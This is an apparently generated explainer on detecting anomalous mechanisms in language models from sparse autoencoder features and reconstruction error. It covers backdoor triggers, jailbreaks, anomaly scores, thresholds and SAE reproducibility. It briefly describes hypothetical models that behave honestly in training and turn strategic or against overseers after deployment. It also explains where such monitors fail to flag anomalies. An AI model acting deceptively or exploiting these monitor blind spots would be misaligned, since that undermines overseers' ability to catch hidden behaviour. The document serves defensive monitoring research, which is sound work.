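# Sparse autoencoder features and reconstruction error as signals of anomalous mechanisms in language models

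## What is an anomalous mechanism, and what does a sparse autoencoder measure?

A language model can reach the same answer through different internal computations. A mechanism is anomalous if it produces an output for a different reason from the one at work on a set of trusted examples. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect such mechanisms from the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that approximates one of these vectors with a few active units, leaving a remainder that those units fail to reconstruct. Several research groups have used SAEs for mechanistic anomaly detection, hoping that an anomalous mechanism activates unusual units or leaves an unusually large remainder. If it does, a monitor could flag a hidden attack while the model is still processing the prompt.

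### The usual reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents about the world. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, some cameras, and a machine-learning system that predicts what the cameras will show. In every trusted case, the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. When the model predicts a diamond on camera in a new case, Christiano asks whether it does so for the normal reason. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the usual explanation, that light keeps bouncing off the same stable object, no longer applies.

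More abstractly, let $f$ be the model combined with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond appears. On a trusted dataset $D$, $f(x)$ varies around its mean for certain reasons. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the gap between $f(x^*)$ and that mean those same reasons explain, and how much needs a new reason. A strange-looking input can still count as normal, because the test concerns how the model handles the input.

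Nobody has yet precisely defined a "reason". ARC's theorists have worked on heuristic arguments, a formal account of explanation that is weaker than proof. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik Jenner acknowledges that the field has no accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism and proposes running experiments anyway. His version of the task involves a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify. The trusted inputs that a detector learns from are its reference set.

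Without a definition of "the usual reason", it is unclear which mechanisms count as anomalous. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, by a former ARC researcher, describes a robber who attacks the vault with a swarm of nanobots. The AI shoots them down with its own swarm, and the diamond stays in place. Nothing like this happened in the reference set, so on a narrow reading of "the usual reason", the successful defence looks as anomalous as tampering with the cameras would. A broad reading can miss real anomalies, such as a model that behaved well in training only because this served its long-term aims, and that later turns on its overseers for the same aims. Christiano had already noticed the problem with the narrow reading. He suggested adding a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond, and looking for the point where the causal histories of the two sensors meet. This would treat a clever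 defence as normal because it still works by keeping the diamond safe, but he did not develop the idea.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions that each included a person's name. The training answers were correct for one group of names, such as "Alice", and followed a faulty rule of thumb for another, such as "Bob". EleutherAI's *MAD research update*, describing an earlier version of the set-up, points out that Bob uses the same fallible method every time but is not always wrong. In an invented example, Bob's rule is to check only the last digit of a sum. If a prompt with Bob's name asks whether 23 + 45 = 68, the model correctly answers yes because the last digits match. With Alice's name, the model would add up the whole sum and give the same answer,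 so a reader who sees only the output can't tell which method it used.

Most of the experimental work uses backdoors and jailbreaks. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Christiano recommended backdoors as a test because they put two clearly different mechanisms into one model, and because the experimenter always knows which inputs contain the trigger. He distinguished finding a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger, which is very hard, from recognising a triggered input as it comes in, which he expected to be radically easier. This report is about the second task.

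A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Nobody deliberately plants a jailbreak in the model, so the case for a separate mechanism rests more on intuition. In the discussion under Jenner's post, a commenter brings up adversarial suffixes, which are strings optimised by a search procedure to force a chosen output. One could build a suffix that makes the model answer "170" to any sum. The answer would no longer depend on the sum, so the model seems to give it for a different reason. A reply notes that when the sum is actually 170, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributes to the answer.

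### Vectors, directions and too many concepts

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers through the residual stream, which does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

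The activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is the content of the residual stream at one token after one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it has 4,096 numbers, and the model has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors. The numbers mean little individually, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers' weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

Directions are more promising. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model encodes each concept as a direction, and an activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present. But a 4,096-dimensional space has only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that.

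*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed how a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions. In the paper's experiments, tiny networks were trained to store five concepts in two dimensions. When all five were usually present at once, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it represented more than two, using directions that were not all perpendicular, which caused some interference between concepts. The paper calls this superposition. It should work much better in a large model, because high-dimensional spaces have room for a great many almost-perpendicular directions. However, the clean demonstration is in toy networks, and the paper says it is unclear how much carries over to real ones.

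### Inside the autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. An SAE does this with two linear maps and a threshold:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number for each unit, and the ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero, which gives the unit's activation $z_i$. The decoder multiplies each activation by that unit's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and adds everything up. A unit together with its decoder direction is a feature. The set of directions is the dictionary, the vector $\mathbf{z}$ for one token is the code, and the number of non-zero entries in the code is its density, or $L_0$. The squared distance between the input and its reconstruction,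 $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$, is the reconstruction error.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of the time, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2 .$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. Without the factor $\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$, training could lower this penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

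The largest dictionary in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. About 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

Even on ordinary text, these SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. The unexplained part includes information the model uses. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature SAE. GPT-4's predictions worsened to the level of a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. Since reconstruction errors are sizeable even on ordinary text, a detector has to look for unusually large ones.

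Some of that background comes from the L1 penalty. Suppose an activation is 5 times a feature's unit-length direction, and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(5-z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = 4.5$. The best code is therefore less than 5 and leaves a squared error of 0.25, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right direction. This shrinkage is one reason researchers looked for other ways to enforce sparsity.

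Gao and colleagues drop the penalty and use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the $k \times B$ largest activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so the number can vary by token and a token with little information can use fewer than $k$ (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. It gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, leaving values above the threshold unchanged and setting values below it to zero. The penalty is then $\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_0$, which is proportional to the number of active features. Because this number changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient for ordinary training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the gradient for each threshold from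 the values in a narrow window around it.

| Version | What keeps the code sparse | Can density vary between tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | A charge on total activation | Yes |
| TopK | Only the $k$ largest activations survive | No |
| BatchTopK | Only the $k \times B$ largest in a batch survive | Yes, around an average of $k$ |
| JumpReLU | A threshold per feature and a charge per active feature | Yes |

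The last column matters for anomaly detection. Suppose four features have encoder values of 0.2, 0.4, 3 and 6 on one token, and 0.2, 3, 4 and 6 on the next. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ has two active features on both tokens. A JumpReLU SAE with every threshold at 0.5 has two on the first and three on the second. A detector that relies on unusual inputs activating more features therefore cannot use a TopK SAE. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) uses only L1-trained SAEs for this reason, since its detector relies partly on density.

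Whoever released the SAEs has often already chosen the design. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses public TopK SAEs with 50 active features per token. For Google's Gemma, it uses a JumpReLU SAE whose number of active features varies around a target of 50. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the training of these SAEs also penalised features that fire very often, which will affect any score based on feature frequency. No single design has become standard, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still compares ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, the last of which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

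### Rivals and a yardstick

An SAE is one way to read an activation vector, and it competes with two simpler methods. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. It computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b$ and flags the input as anomalous if the result exceeds a threshold. Training it requires examples of both normal and anomalous inputs, so somebody must already have caught or made some attacks.

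The Mahalanobis distance needs only the reference set. It is the distance from the reference mean, in units of the reference data's own spread in each direction:

$$D(\mathbf{x}) = \sqrt{(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean of the reference activations and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 10 along another, with no correlation between them. A point 5 units from the mean along the first axis has a distance of 5, while a point 5 units from the mean along the second has a distance of 0.5. A small deviation in a direction where the reference data vary little can therefore count for more than a large deviation in a direction where they vary a lot.

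Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous input a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. For example, if two anomalous inputs score 9 and 4, and three normal inputs score 6, 3 and 1, there are six pairs of one anomalous and one normal input. The 9 is higher than all three normal scores and the 4 is higher than two of them, so the detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83. AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold or on how rare attacks are in practice, so a detector with a high AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

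This measure can also show whether Bob's method is detectable when his answer is right. In tests by Johnston and colleagues, the strongest detector on Mistral, which read raw activations and could also learn from unlabelled test data, reached an average AUROC of 0.93 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.96 where they differ. On Llama, the same method reached 0.81 and 0.77. The activations therefore carry information that the answers lack, though some of it may come from the names in the prompts. When Johnston and colleagues replaced the single pair of names with a larger and more varied set, detection improved only on modular addition and got much worse on many other tasks.

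### Three traces, or none

Suresh and colleagues assume that the SAE has learned a useful approximation of the model's representation space. The SAE should then need more features, often rarely used ones, to describe inputs far from the training data, or reconstruct those inputs badly, or both. The same reasoning suggests that an anomalous mechanism could leave three kinds of trace in the SAE's output.

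An anomalous mechanism can show up as the firing of a rarely used feature. This happens when the autoencoder's dictionary contains a direction that the unusual computation uses but ordinary text rarely activates. The simplest detector of this kind counts the active features that never fired on the reference set, and Johnston and colleagues included this count among their scores.

An anomaly can also be an unusual combination of features. A feature for legal language and a feature for baby talk may each be common but almost never fire on the same token. Counts of individual features won't catch this, and neither will a Mahalanobis distance that treats all features as independent, which Johnston and colleagues also tried on SAE codes. The detector needs some information about which features fire together.

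The remaining trace is a large reconstruction error, which should appear when the dictionary lacks the direction in use. Suppose a trigger adds a component 5 units long to an otherwise ordinary activation, and the nearest decoder direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. That feature can reconstruct at most 3 units along its own direction. By Pythagoras, this leaves a perpendicular remainder 4 units long, which adds 16 to the squared error. Other features could in principle reconstruct the remainder, because a dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, but the sparsity rule limits their use. When a direction is missing, an L1 or JumpReLU SAE may therefore produce a denser code, a larger error, or both, whereas a TopK SAE cannot activate more than k features.

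Researchers have long used reconstruction error to detect anomalies outside language models. *Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes the standard method for tabular data, which is to train an autoencoder on normal records and flag any record it reconstructs poorly. On ADBench, a standard benchmark for anomaly detection, the plain autoencoder is among the strongest methods that need no labels. The analogy with SAEs is loose because those autoencoders pass the data through a layer narrower than the input, so they cannot copy everything. An SAE's middle layer is far wider than its input, and only the sparsity constraint stops it from copying.

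A fourth possibility is that the unusual computation leaves no trace, because it uses only ordinary features in ordinary combinations and leaves an ordinary reconstruction error. Christiano's proposal allows for this. He discusses a model that gives honest predictions in training because honesty serves its purposes there, and strategic ones after deployment. He expects both behaviours to involve the same parts of the model, but hopes that a good enough account of mechanisms would still separate them. The reason the answers vary changes from the model's beliefs about the world in training to its strategy after deployment, but the list of active features might not show this change.

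This might happen in the sum with Bob's name on it. Adding 23 and 45 in full includes working out the last digit, so features for the last digit are presumably active for Alice as well. If the model reaches Bob's answer with those features and merely skips the tens, his code contains no feature that hers lacks, and it may have slightly fewer active features. A detector that looks for extra features will therefore miss the anomaly. A detector of combinations might catch it, provided that the SAE is at a layer where the two codes differ. The SAE that Suresh and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B encodes the residual stream at layer 19 of 32. Two prompts can have identical codes for the current token at that layer and still be processed differently afterwards, because the later layers also use what the model has stored at other tokens.

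## How are feature activations turned into an anomaly score?

For each token, an SAE produces a code and a reconstruction error, which a detector must turn into a single number to compare with a threshold. Researchers have tried at least four ways of doing this with language models, and the resulting scores can rank the same codes in different orders.

### Counting features

The simplest score is code density, the number of features active on a token:

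$$L_0(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0]$$

Suresh and colleagues treat density as a rough measure of description length. A density is only meaningful when compared with others from the same SAE, because the number of active features also depends on how the SAE was trained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a ReLU SAE on one layer of Gemma 2 2B averaged about 1,290 active features per token. The average was 914 with a slightly stronger sparsity penalty, and 1,400 with the original penalty but a hundredth of the training data.

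A TopK SAE fixes each token's density at $k$ active features, but the number of distinct features across a prompt can still vary. With $k = 50$, a prompt of 100 tokens could use as few as 50 distinct features or as many as 5,000. If a BatchTopK SAE selects features across a batch, a token's density depends on the other tokens in the batch. Implementations usually switch to a fixed threshold after training, which removes this dependence.

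Johnston and colleagues used their count of never-seen features with TopK SAEs. If $S$ is the set of features that fired at least once on the reference set, the count is

$$N(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbf{1}[z_i > 0].$$

The number of active features that never fired in the reference set can range from 0 to $k$ even when the density is fixed. However, this count depends heavily on the size of the reference set. If tokens are independent, a feature that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens has a probability of $(1-p)^n$ of never firing in $n$ tokens. For $p = 0.0001$, this is 90% with 1,000 reference tokens and less than 0.01% with 100,000. A small reference set therefore makes many ordinary rare features look new. A large one has the opposite problem, because a single firing excludes a feature from the count, however rare the feature is.

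### Distance from the average code

A score that uses frequencies avoids this all-or-nothing treatment. One such score is the Mahalanobis distance on the code. If the detector treats features as independent, the covariance matrix is diagonal and the squared distance is a simple sum:

$$D^2(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i \frac{(z_i - m_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Here $m_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of feature $i$ on the reference set.

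To see how this treats rarity, suppose that a feature has strength 1 whenever it fires and that it fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so when it fires it contributes

$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p},$$

which is the odds against its firing. A feature with a frequency of 0.05 contributes 19, and one with a frequency of 0.0001 contributes 9,999. A feature that never fired on the reference set has zero variance and would make the distance infinite, so the detector needs some minimum variance. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, adds 0.001 to each variance in a Mahalanobis detector built on other summaries of a model's activations. In our example, the same constant would give a never-seen feature a contribution of 1,000 and reduce the one with frequency 0.0001 to about 909. The choice of constant therefore largely decides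 how much the rarest features count.

Unlike either count, the distance also responds to missing features. If a feature that normally fires on 90% of tokens doesn't fire, it contributes $0.9/0.1 = 9$. This could help detect an anomaly like Bob's sum, which may activate fewer features than usual.

However, anomalous inputs are not always far from normal ones, even when the two groups are easy to tell apart. Saghir used nine measurements of how activations change between layers and tested detectors on hateful and ordinary tweets of similar length. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached an AUROC of 0.644. Using the same measurements, distance from the ordinary tweets scored 0.444, worse than guessing. The hateful tweets had a more distant centre but were more tightly clustered. A group's mean squared distance from the reference centre is the squared distance between the two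 centres plus the group's total variance. With nine independent measurements, each with a variance of 1, the reference group has a mean squared distance of 9. A second group whose centre is 1 unit away, with a variance of 0.5 on each measurement, has a mean squared distance of $1 + 4.5 = 5.5$, so its members will usually get lower anomaly scores than the reference data. The same could happen with SAE codes, for example if every triggered prompt produced nearly the same code.

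On Llama, the never-seen count averaged an AUROC of 0.74 across the question sets Johnston and colleagues used, and the distance averaged 0.73. Adding information about strength and frequency did not help there.

### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with feature rarity in what they call the energy score:

$$F(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

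Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the fraction of that data on which feature $i$ fires. The score therefore defines anomalies relative to that data. Using a trusted reference set instead would require re-estimating $s$ and $p_i$ on that set.

The logarithm comes from a simple probability model. Let $a_i$ be 1 if feature $i$ fires and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that features fire independently. The probability of a whole on-off pattern is then

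$$P(\mathbf{a}) = \prod_i p_i^{a_i}(1-p_i)^{1-a_i}.$$

Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum that is larger for less likely patterns:

$$-\log P(\mathbf{a}) = -\sum_i \log(1-p_i) + \sum_i a_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum is the same for every token, so it cannot affect the ranking. The second sum is the feature term of the energy score, with $a_i$ in place of $z_i$. Both the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance therefore use the odds against a feature firing, but the energy score takes the logarithm of those odds, which makes it much less sensitive to extreme rarity.

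Replacing $a_i$ with $z_i$ breaks the link to probability. A proper likelihood would need to say how strong each feature usually is when it fires. Suppose those strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean $m_i$. Each active feature then contributes

$$\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i} + \log m_i + \frac{z_i}{m_i}.$$

This version measures a feature's strength relative to its usual strength and adds the result to rarity. The energy score instead multiplies rarity by raw strength. A feature with frequency 0.05 that fires at its usual strength of 10 contributes 29.4 to the energy score, while a feature with frequency 0.0001 at strength 1 contributes only 9.2. Doubling every activation doubles the feature term, even though the same features are active in the same proportions. For a feature that fires on more than half of all tokens, the logarithm is negative, so stronger firing lowers the score.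 The energy score may still work well in practice, but it is a heuristic, and its values are not log-probabilities.

Even with every strength set to 1, a token with no rare features can score higher than a token with two, because it has more active features. A token with 40 active features, each with a frequency of 0.05, scores about 118, since each feature contributes $\log 19 \approx 2.94$. Replacing two of them with features that fire once in 10,000 tokens, which contribute about 9.21 each, raises the total to about 130. A token with 52 features of frequency 0.05 scores about 153.

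The table compares all four scores on these codes. It assumes that the reference set for the never-seen count is too small to contain either rare feature, and that the frequencies for the other scores come from a larger sample. It leaves out reconstruction error and the silent features' tiny contributions to the distance.

| Active features | Density | Never-seen features | Squared distance | Energy (feature term) |
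|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of frequency 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 760 | 118 |
| 38 of frequency 0.05 and 2 of frequency 0.0001 | 40 | 2 | 20,720 | 130 |
| 52 of frequency 0.05 | 52 | 0 | 988 | 153 |

The never-seen count and the distance rank the code with the rare features first, while density and energy rank the denser code first. In the energy score, swapping a common feature for one of the rare ones adds 6.27, about as much as two extra common features. Outweighing the 12 extra features in the last row would take six such swaps. A harmless token that carries a lot of information could therefore score higher than a token on which a trigger activates two very rare features. Dividing the feature term by the density would put the code with the rare features first again (3.26 per feature, against 2.94 for the other two codes), but the score would then ignore density altogether.

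The two terms of the energy score are also unbalanced. Suresh and colleagues divide the error by its median to make the terms similar in size, but a token with the median error then contributes exactly 1 to the error term. The mean energy was 527.9 for their 25-million-parameter GPT-2 on its clean training text from TinyStories, a corpus of simple generated stories. Unless a few tokens have enormous errors, almost all of this comes from the features. The error on a token would have to rise to about four times the median to add as much energy as one extra feature of frequency 0.05 and strength 1. A detector meant to catch directions missing from the dictionary would do better to report the error separately, or to divide each term by its own standard deviation on the reference set.

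An anomaly score can also ignore the overall strength of the activations. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained TopK SAEs on several layers of image classifiers. At each layer, they take the cosine similarity between the image's feature activations and the average activations for the class that the classifier predicts. They average this similarity over layers and flag images that score low. Doubling every activation doesn't change the cosine, and the method works even if every image activates the same number of features. With a vision transformer, it had an average AUROC of 0.924 on images from outside the training categories, against 0.894 for the best of seven other methods. A language model usually has no predicted class, so a detector would need another basis for comparison, such as reference prompts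 for the same task.

### From tokens to a prompt

All these formulas score one token, but an operator usually needs a decision about a whole prompt. One option is to score only the last token, which can draw on everything before it in a model that reads from left to right. Other options are to take the mean or maximum score over all tokens, or to count the distinct features that fire anywhere in the prompt. In one paper, Suresh and colleagues average the energy score over each text sample, count distinct features over the sequence in their typo experiments, and use only the last prompt token in their jailbreak experiments. A result obtained with one method may not hold for another.

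Averaging the token scores works badly when an anomaly is short. If ordinary tokens score 118 and a five-token trigger scores 153 per token, the mean over a 1,000-token prompt is 118.2, barely above the score of an ordinary token. The maximum is 153, but taking the maximum also picks up chance outliers. If each ordinary token has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 10% for a 100-token prompt and 63% for a 1,000-token prompt.

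A compromise is to average over a short sliding window and take the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) includes this among its methods for combining token scores from trained probes. With a ten-token window, the prompt above would score 135.5, because the highest-scoring window contains all five trigger tokens and five ordinary ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) uses ten-token windows with learned weights to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It also tests a probe that keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions, so that a long harmless context cannot dilute a short harmful passage. These probes are trained on labelled examples that show which tokens matter, whereas an SAE score is built without labelled attacks, so chance outliers are probably a worse problem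 for it.

The reference statistics should come from the same token positions as the scores. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits probe directions to the last token of each text. Applying them to every token and taking the maximum lowered the AUROC in every case. The paper attributes the drop to directions fitted at one position failing to transfer to others, but it does not test directions fitted to all positions. If chat prompts always end with the same formatting token, a feature for that token will be rare across all text but present on every last token, so the energy score should use feature frequencies measured on last tokens.

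A score can also appear to detect anomalies when it is only tracking prompt length. Longer prompts have more chances to activate new features, so the number of distinct features tends to grow with length whether or not anything is wrong. Saghir tested a score based on how token representations spread out and drift. It separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared messages of similar length. On a set of jailbreaks, it fell from 0.836 to 0.455. That score does not use SAEs, but the same problem arises in any experiment that compares long attacks with short ordinary prompts. An easy precaution is to compare each prompt with reference prompts of similar length.

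### Setting the threshold

The most direct way to set a threshold is to choose a quantile of the reference scores. If the threshold is the 99th percentile, about 1% of new prompts that resemble the reference set will raise a false alarm. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it needs a lot of data, because only ten of 1,000 reference prompts lie above the 99th percentile.

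A z-score threshold uses the reference mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ instead, and flags anything above $\mu + c\sigma$. Suresh and colleagues tested several values of $c$ on their small GPT-2, using text with typos in 80% of the words as the anomalous class. With $c = 0.5$, the detector caught every anomalous sample but flagged 30% of the clean ones. With $c = 2$, it caught 99.8% and flagged 2.3% of the clean samples, and with $c = 3$ it caught 88.6% and flagged 0.2%. These false-alarm rates are close to those of a normal distribution (31%, 2.3% and 0.1%), so here a z-score and a quantile would have given nearly the same threshold.

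The best value in that experiment was $c = 2$, but one can only know this by looking at the anomalous samples. Suresh and colleagues note that the best threshold depends on the type and size of the shift. The false-alarm rate also matters more in deployment than in a balanced test. If 100 out of a million prompts are attacks, a detector with these rates would catch nearly all 100 and raise about 23,000 false alarms.

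When a detector has several scores for each prompt, such as density and error at different layers, it can combine them with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the reference points without any examples of anomalies. Suresh and colleagues applied one to jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, using only the number of extra active features as input. It correctly classified 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of unsuccessful ones. With a single input, a one-class machine can do little more than set a range of normal values, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works with several scores.

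If labelled attacks are available, an operator can use them to choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms. Kramár and colleagues set their probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of these errors on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for harmless traffic. They also try using two thresholds. The probe classifies prompts that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a separate language model classifies the rest. In one configuration, the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model, and the two together made fewer errors than either alone. An SAE score that is too noisy to block prompts by itself could serve as a first filter in the same way.

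### Does the score survive retraining?

A detector is hard to trust if its scores depend on the random seed used to train its SAE. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched features between the two SAEs and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same counterpart. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of them on Pythia 160M, a small open model, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30% on Llama 3 8B. The features that fired least often tended to be the ones that no other seed reproduced. Scores that give rare features more weight may therefore rely most on the least reproducible features.

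How often features are unstable depends on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. About 10% of features were unstable with $k = 64$, compared with 3–5% for JumpReLU SAEs and below 1% for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. At similar densities, however, the L1 SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations. Choosing an L1 SAE for its variable density therefore also gives more reproducible features, but a larger background error.

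The total score might stay the same even if individual features change. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace, so each run seems to divide that subspace differently. Removing these features also had little effect on reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* similarly found that reconstruction quality levels off long before features stabilize. BatchTopK SAEs trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed Gemma's activations about as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29% of their features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE.

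The energy score can change depending on how an SAE divides a direction into features. Suppose one SAE represents an unusual direction with a single feature of strength 1 and frequency 0.0001, which contributes 9.2. Another SAE represents the same direction with two perpendicular features, each of strength 0.71. If both are as rare as the single feature, they contribute 13.0 in total, so the direction still stands out, although the threshold needs adjusting. But if each feature often appears separately in ordinary text, at a frequency of 0.05, they contribute only 4.2, because only their combination is unusual and the energy score does not measure combinations.

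To test whether the energy score depends on the random seed, Suresh and colleagues retrained their GPT-2 SAEs from three more random initialisations. The distribution of scores for clean text barely changed between seeds, and neither did the distribution for text with typos. This is good evidence that the score's overall behaviour does not depend on one particular seed. But the SAEs were of the L1 type, which is the most reproducible, and typos throughout a text affect many tokens and features at once, whereas a backdoor trigger might activate only one or two rare features. Two SAEs can also produce the same distribution of scores while giving high scores to different prompts. A stricter test would score the same prompts with each SAE and check whether the rankings agree.

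An operator could average the scores from several SAEs, though this multiplies the compute needed to run the detector. Gerasimov and colleagues offer an alternative that needs less compute. They pooled the features of several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained a new dictionary of the original size from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, this selection could harm anomaly detection, because a rarity score depends on features that seldom fire, and the unstable features it discards fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones.

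## Can rare combinations of features be told from ordinary variety?

The energy score and the two feature counts treat features one at a time, so a rare combination of ordinary features gets an ordinary score. Suppose one feature fires on the 2% of reference prompts that ask for something dangerous, and another fires on the 50% where the model starts a cooperative answer. If the two were independent, 1,000 of 100,000 reference prompts would activate both. In a safety-trained model, perhaps none do, because the model refuses dangerous requests. A jailbreak that activates both features needn't activate any rare feature, but the pair is a strong sign that something has changed.

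A missing feature can also signal an anomaly. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) looks for safety features that are active when a model refuses a harmful prompt and inactive when a jailbreak succeeds. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what one block of the model does to its input. The paper measures a feature's importance by setting the feature to zero on refused prompts and counting how often the model then complies. This search needs labelled jailbreaks, whereas an anomaly detector would have to learn from the reference set alone that the "dangerous request" feature normally comes with a "refusal" feature.

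Some evidence suggests that combinations of features carry meaning of their own. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) classifies 37 cases in which two SAE features overlap. In 14, the overlap was a true conjunction of the two features' concepts. In another seven, it was a clean concept of its own, although a language model found nothing in common between the two features.

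### Most pairs never appear in the reference set

A dictionary of 65,536 features has about 2.1 billion possible pairs. A token with 50 active features contains 1,225 pairs, so 100,000 reference tokens can cover at most 122.5 million, less than 6% of the total.

If two features fire independently with frequencies $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected number of joint firings in $n$ tokens is $E = n\,p_i\,p_j$, and the chance of seeing none is about $e^{-E}$. Two features of frequency 0.001 fire together on average once in a million tokens. With 100,000 reference tokens, $E = 0.1$ and the pair is absent about 90% of the time. A normal token with ten such features contains 45 pairs, of which about 41 will be absent from the reference tokens. The number of unseen pairs would therefore mostly reflect the number of rare features.

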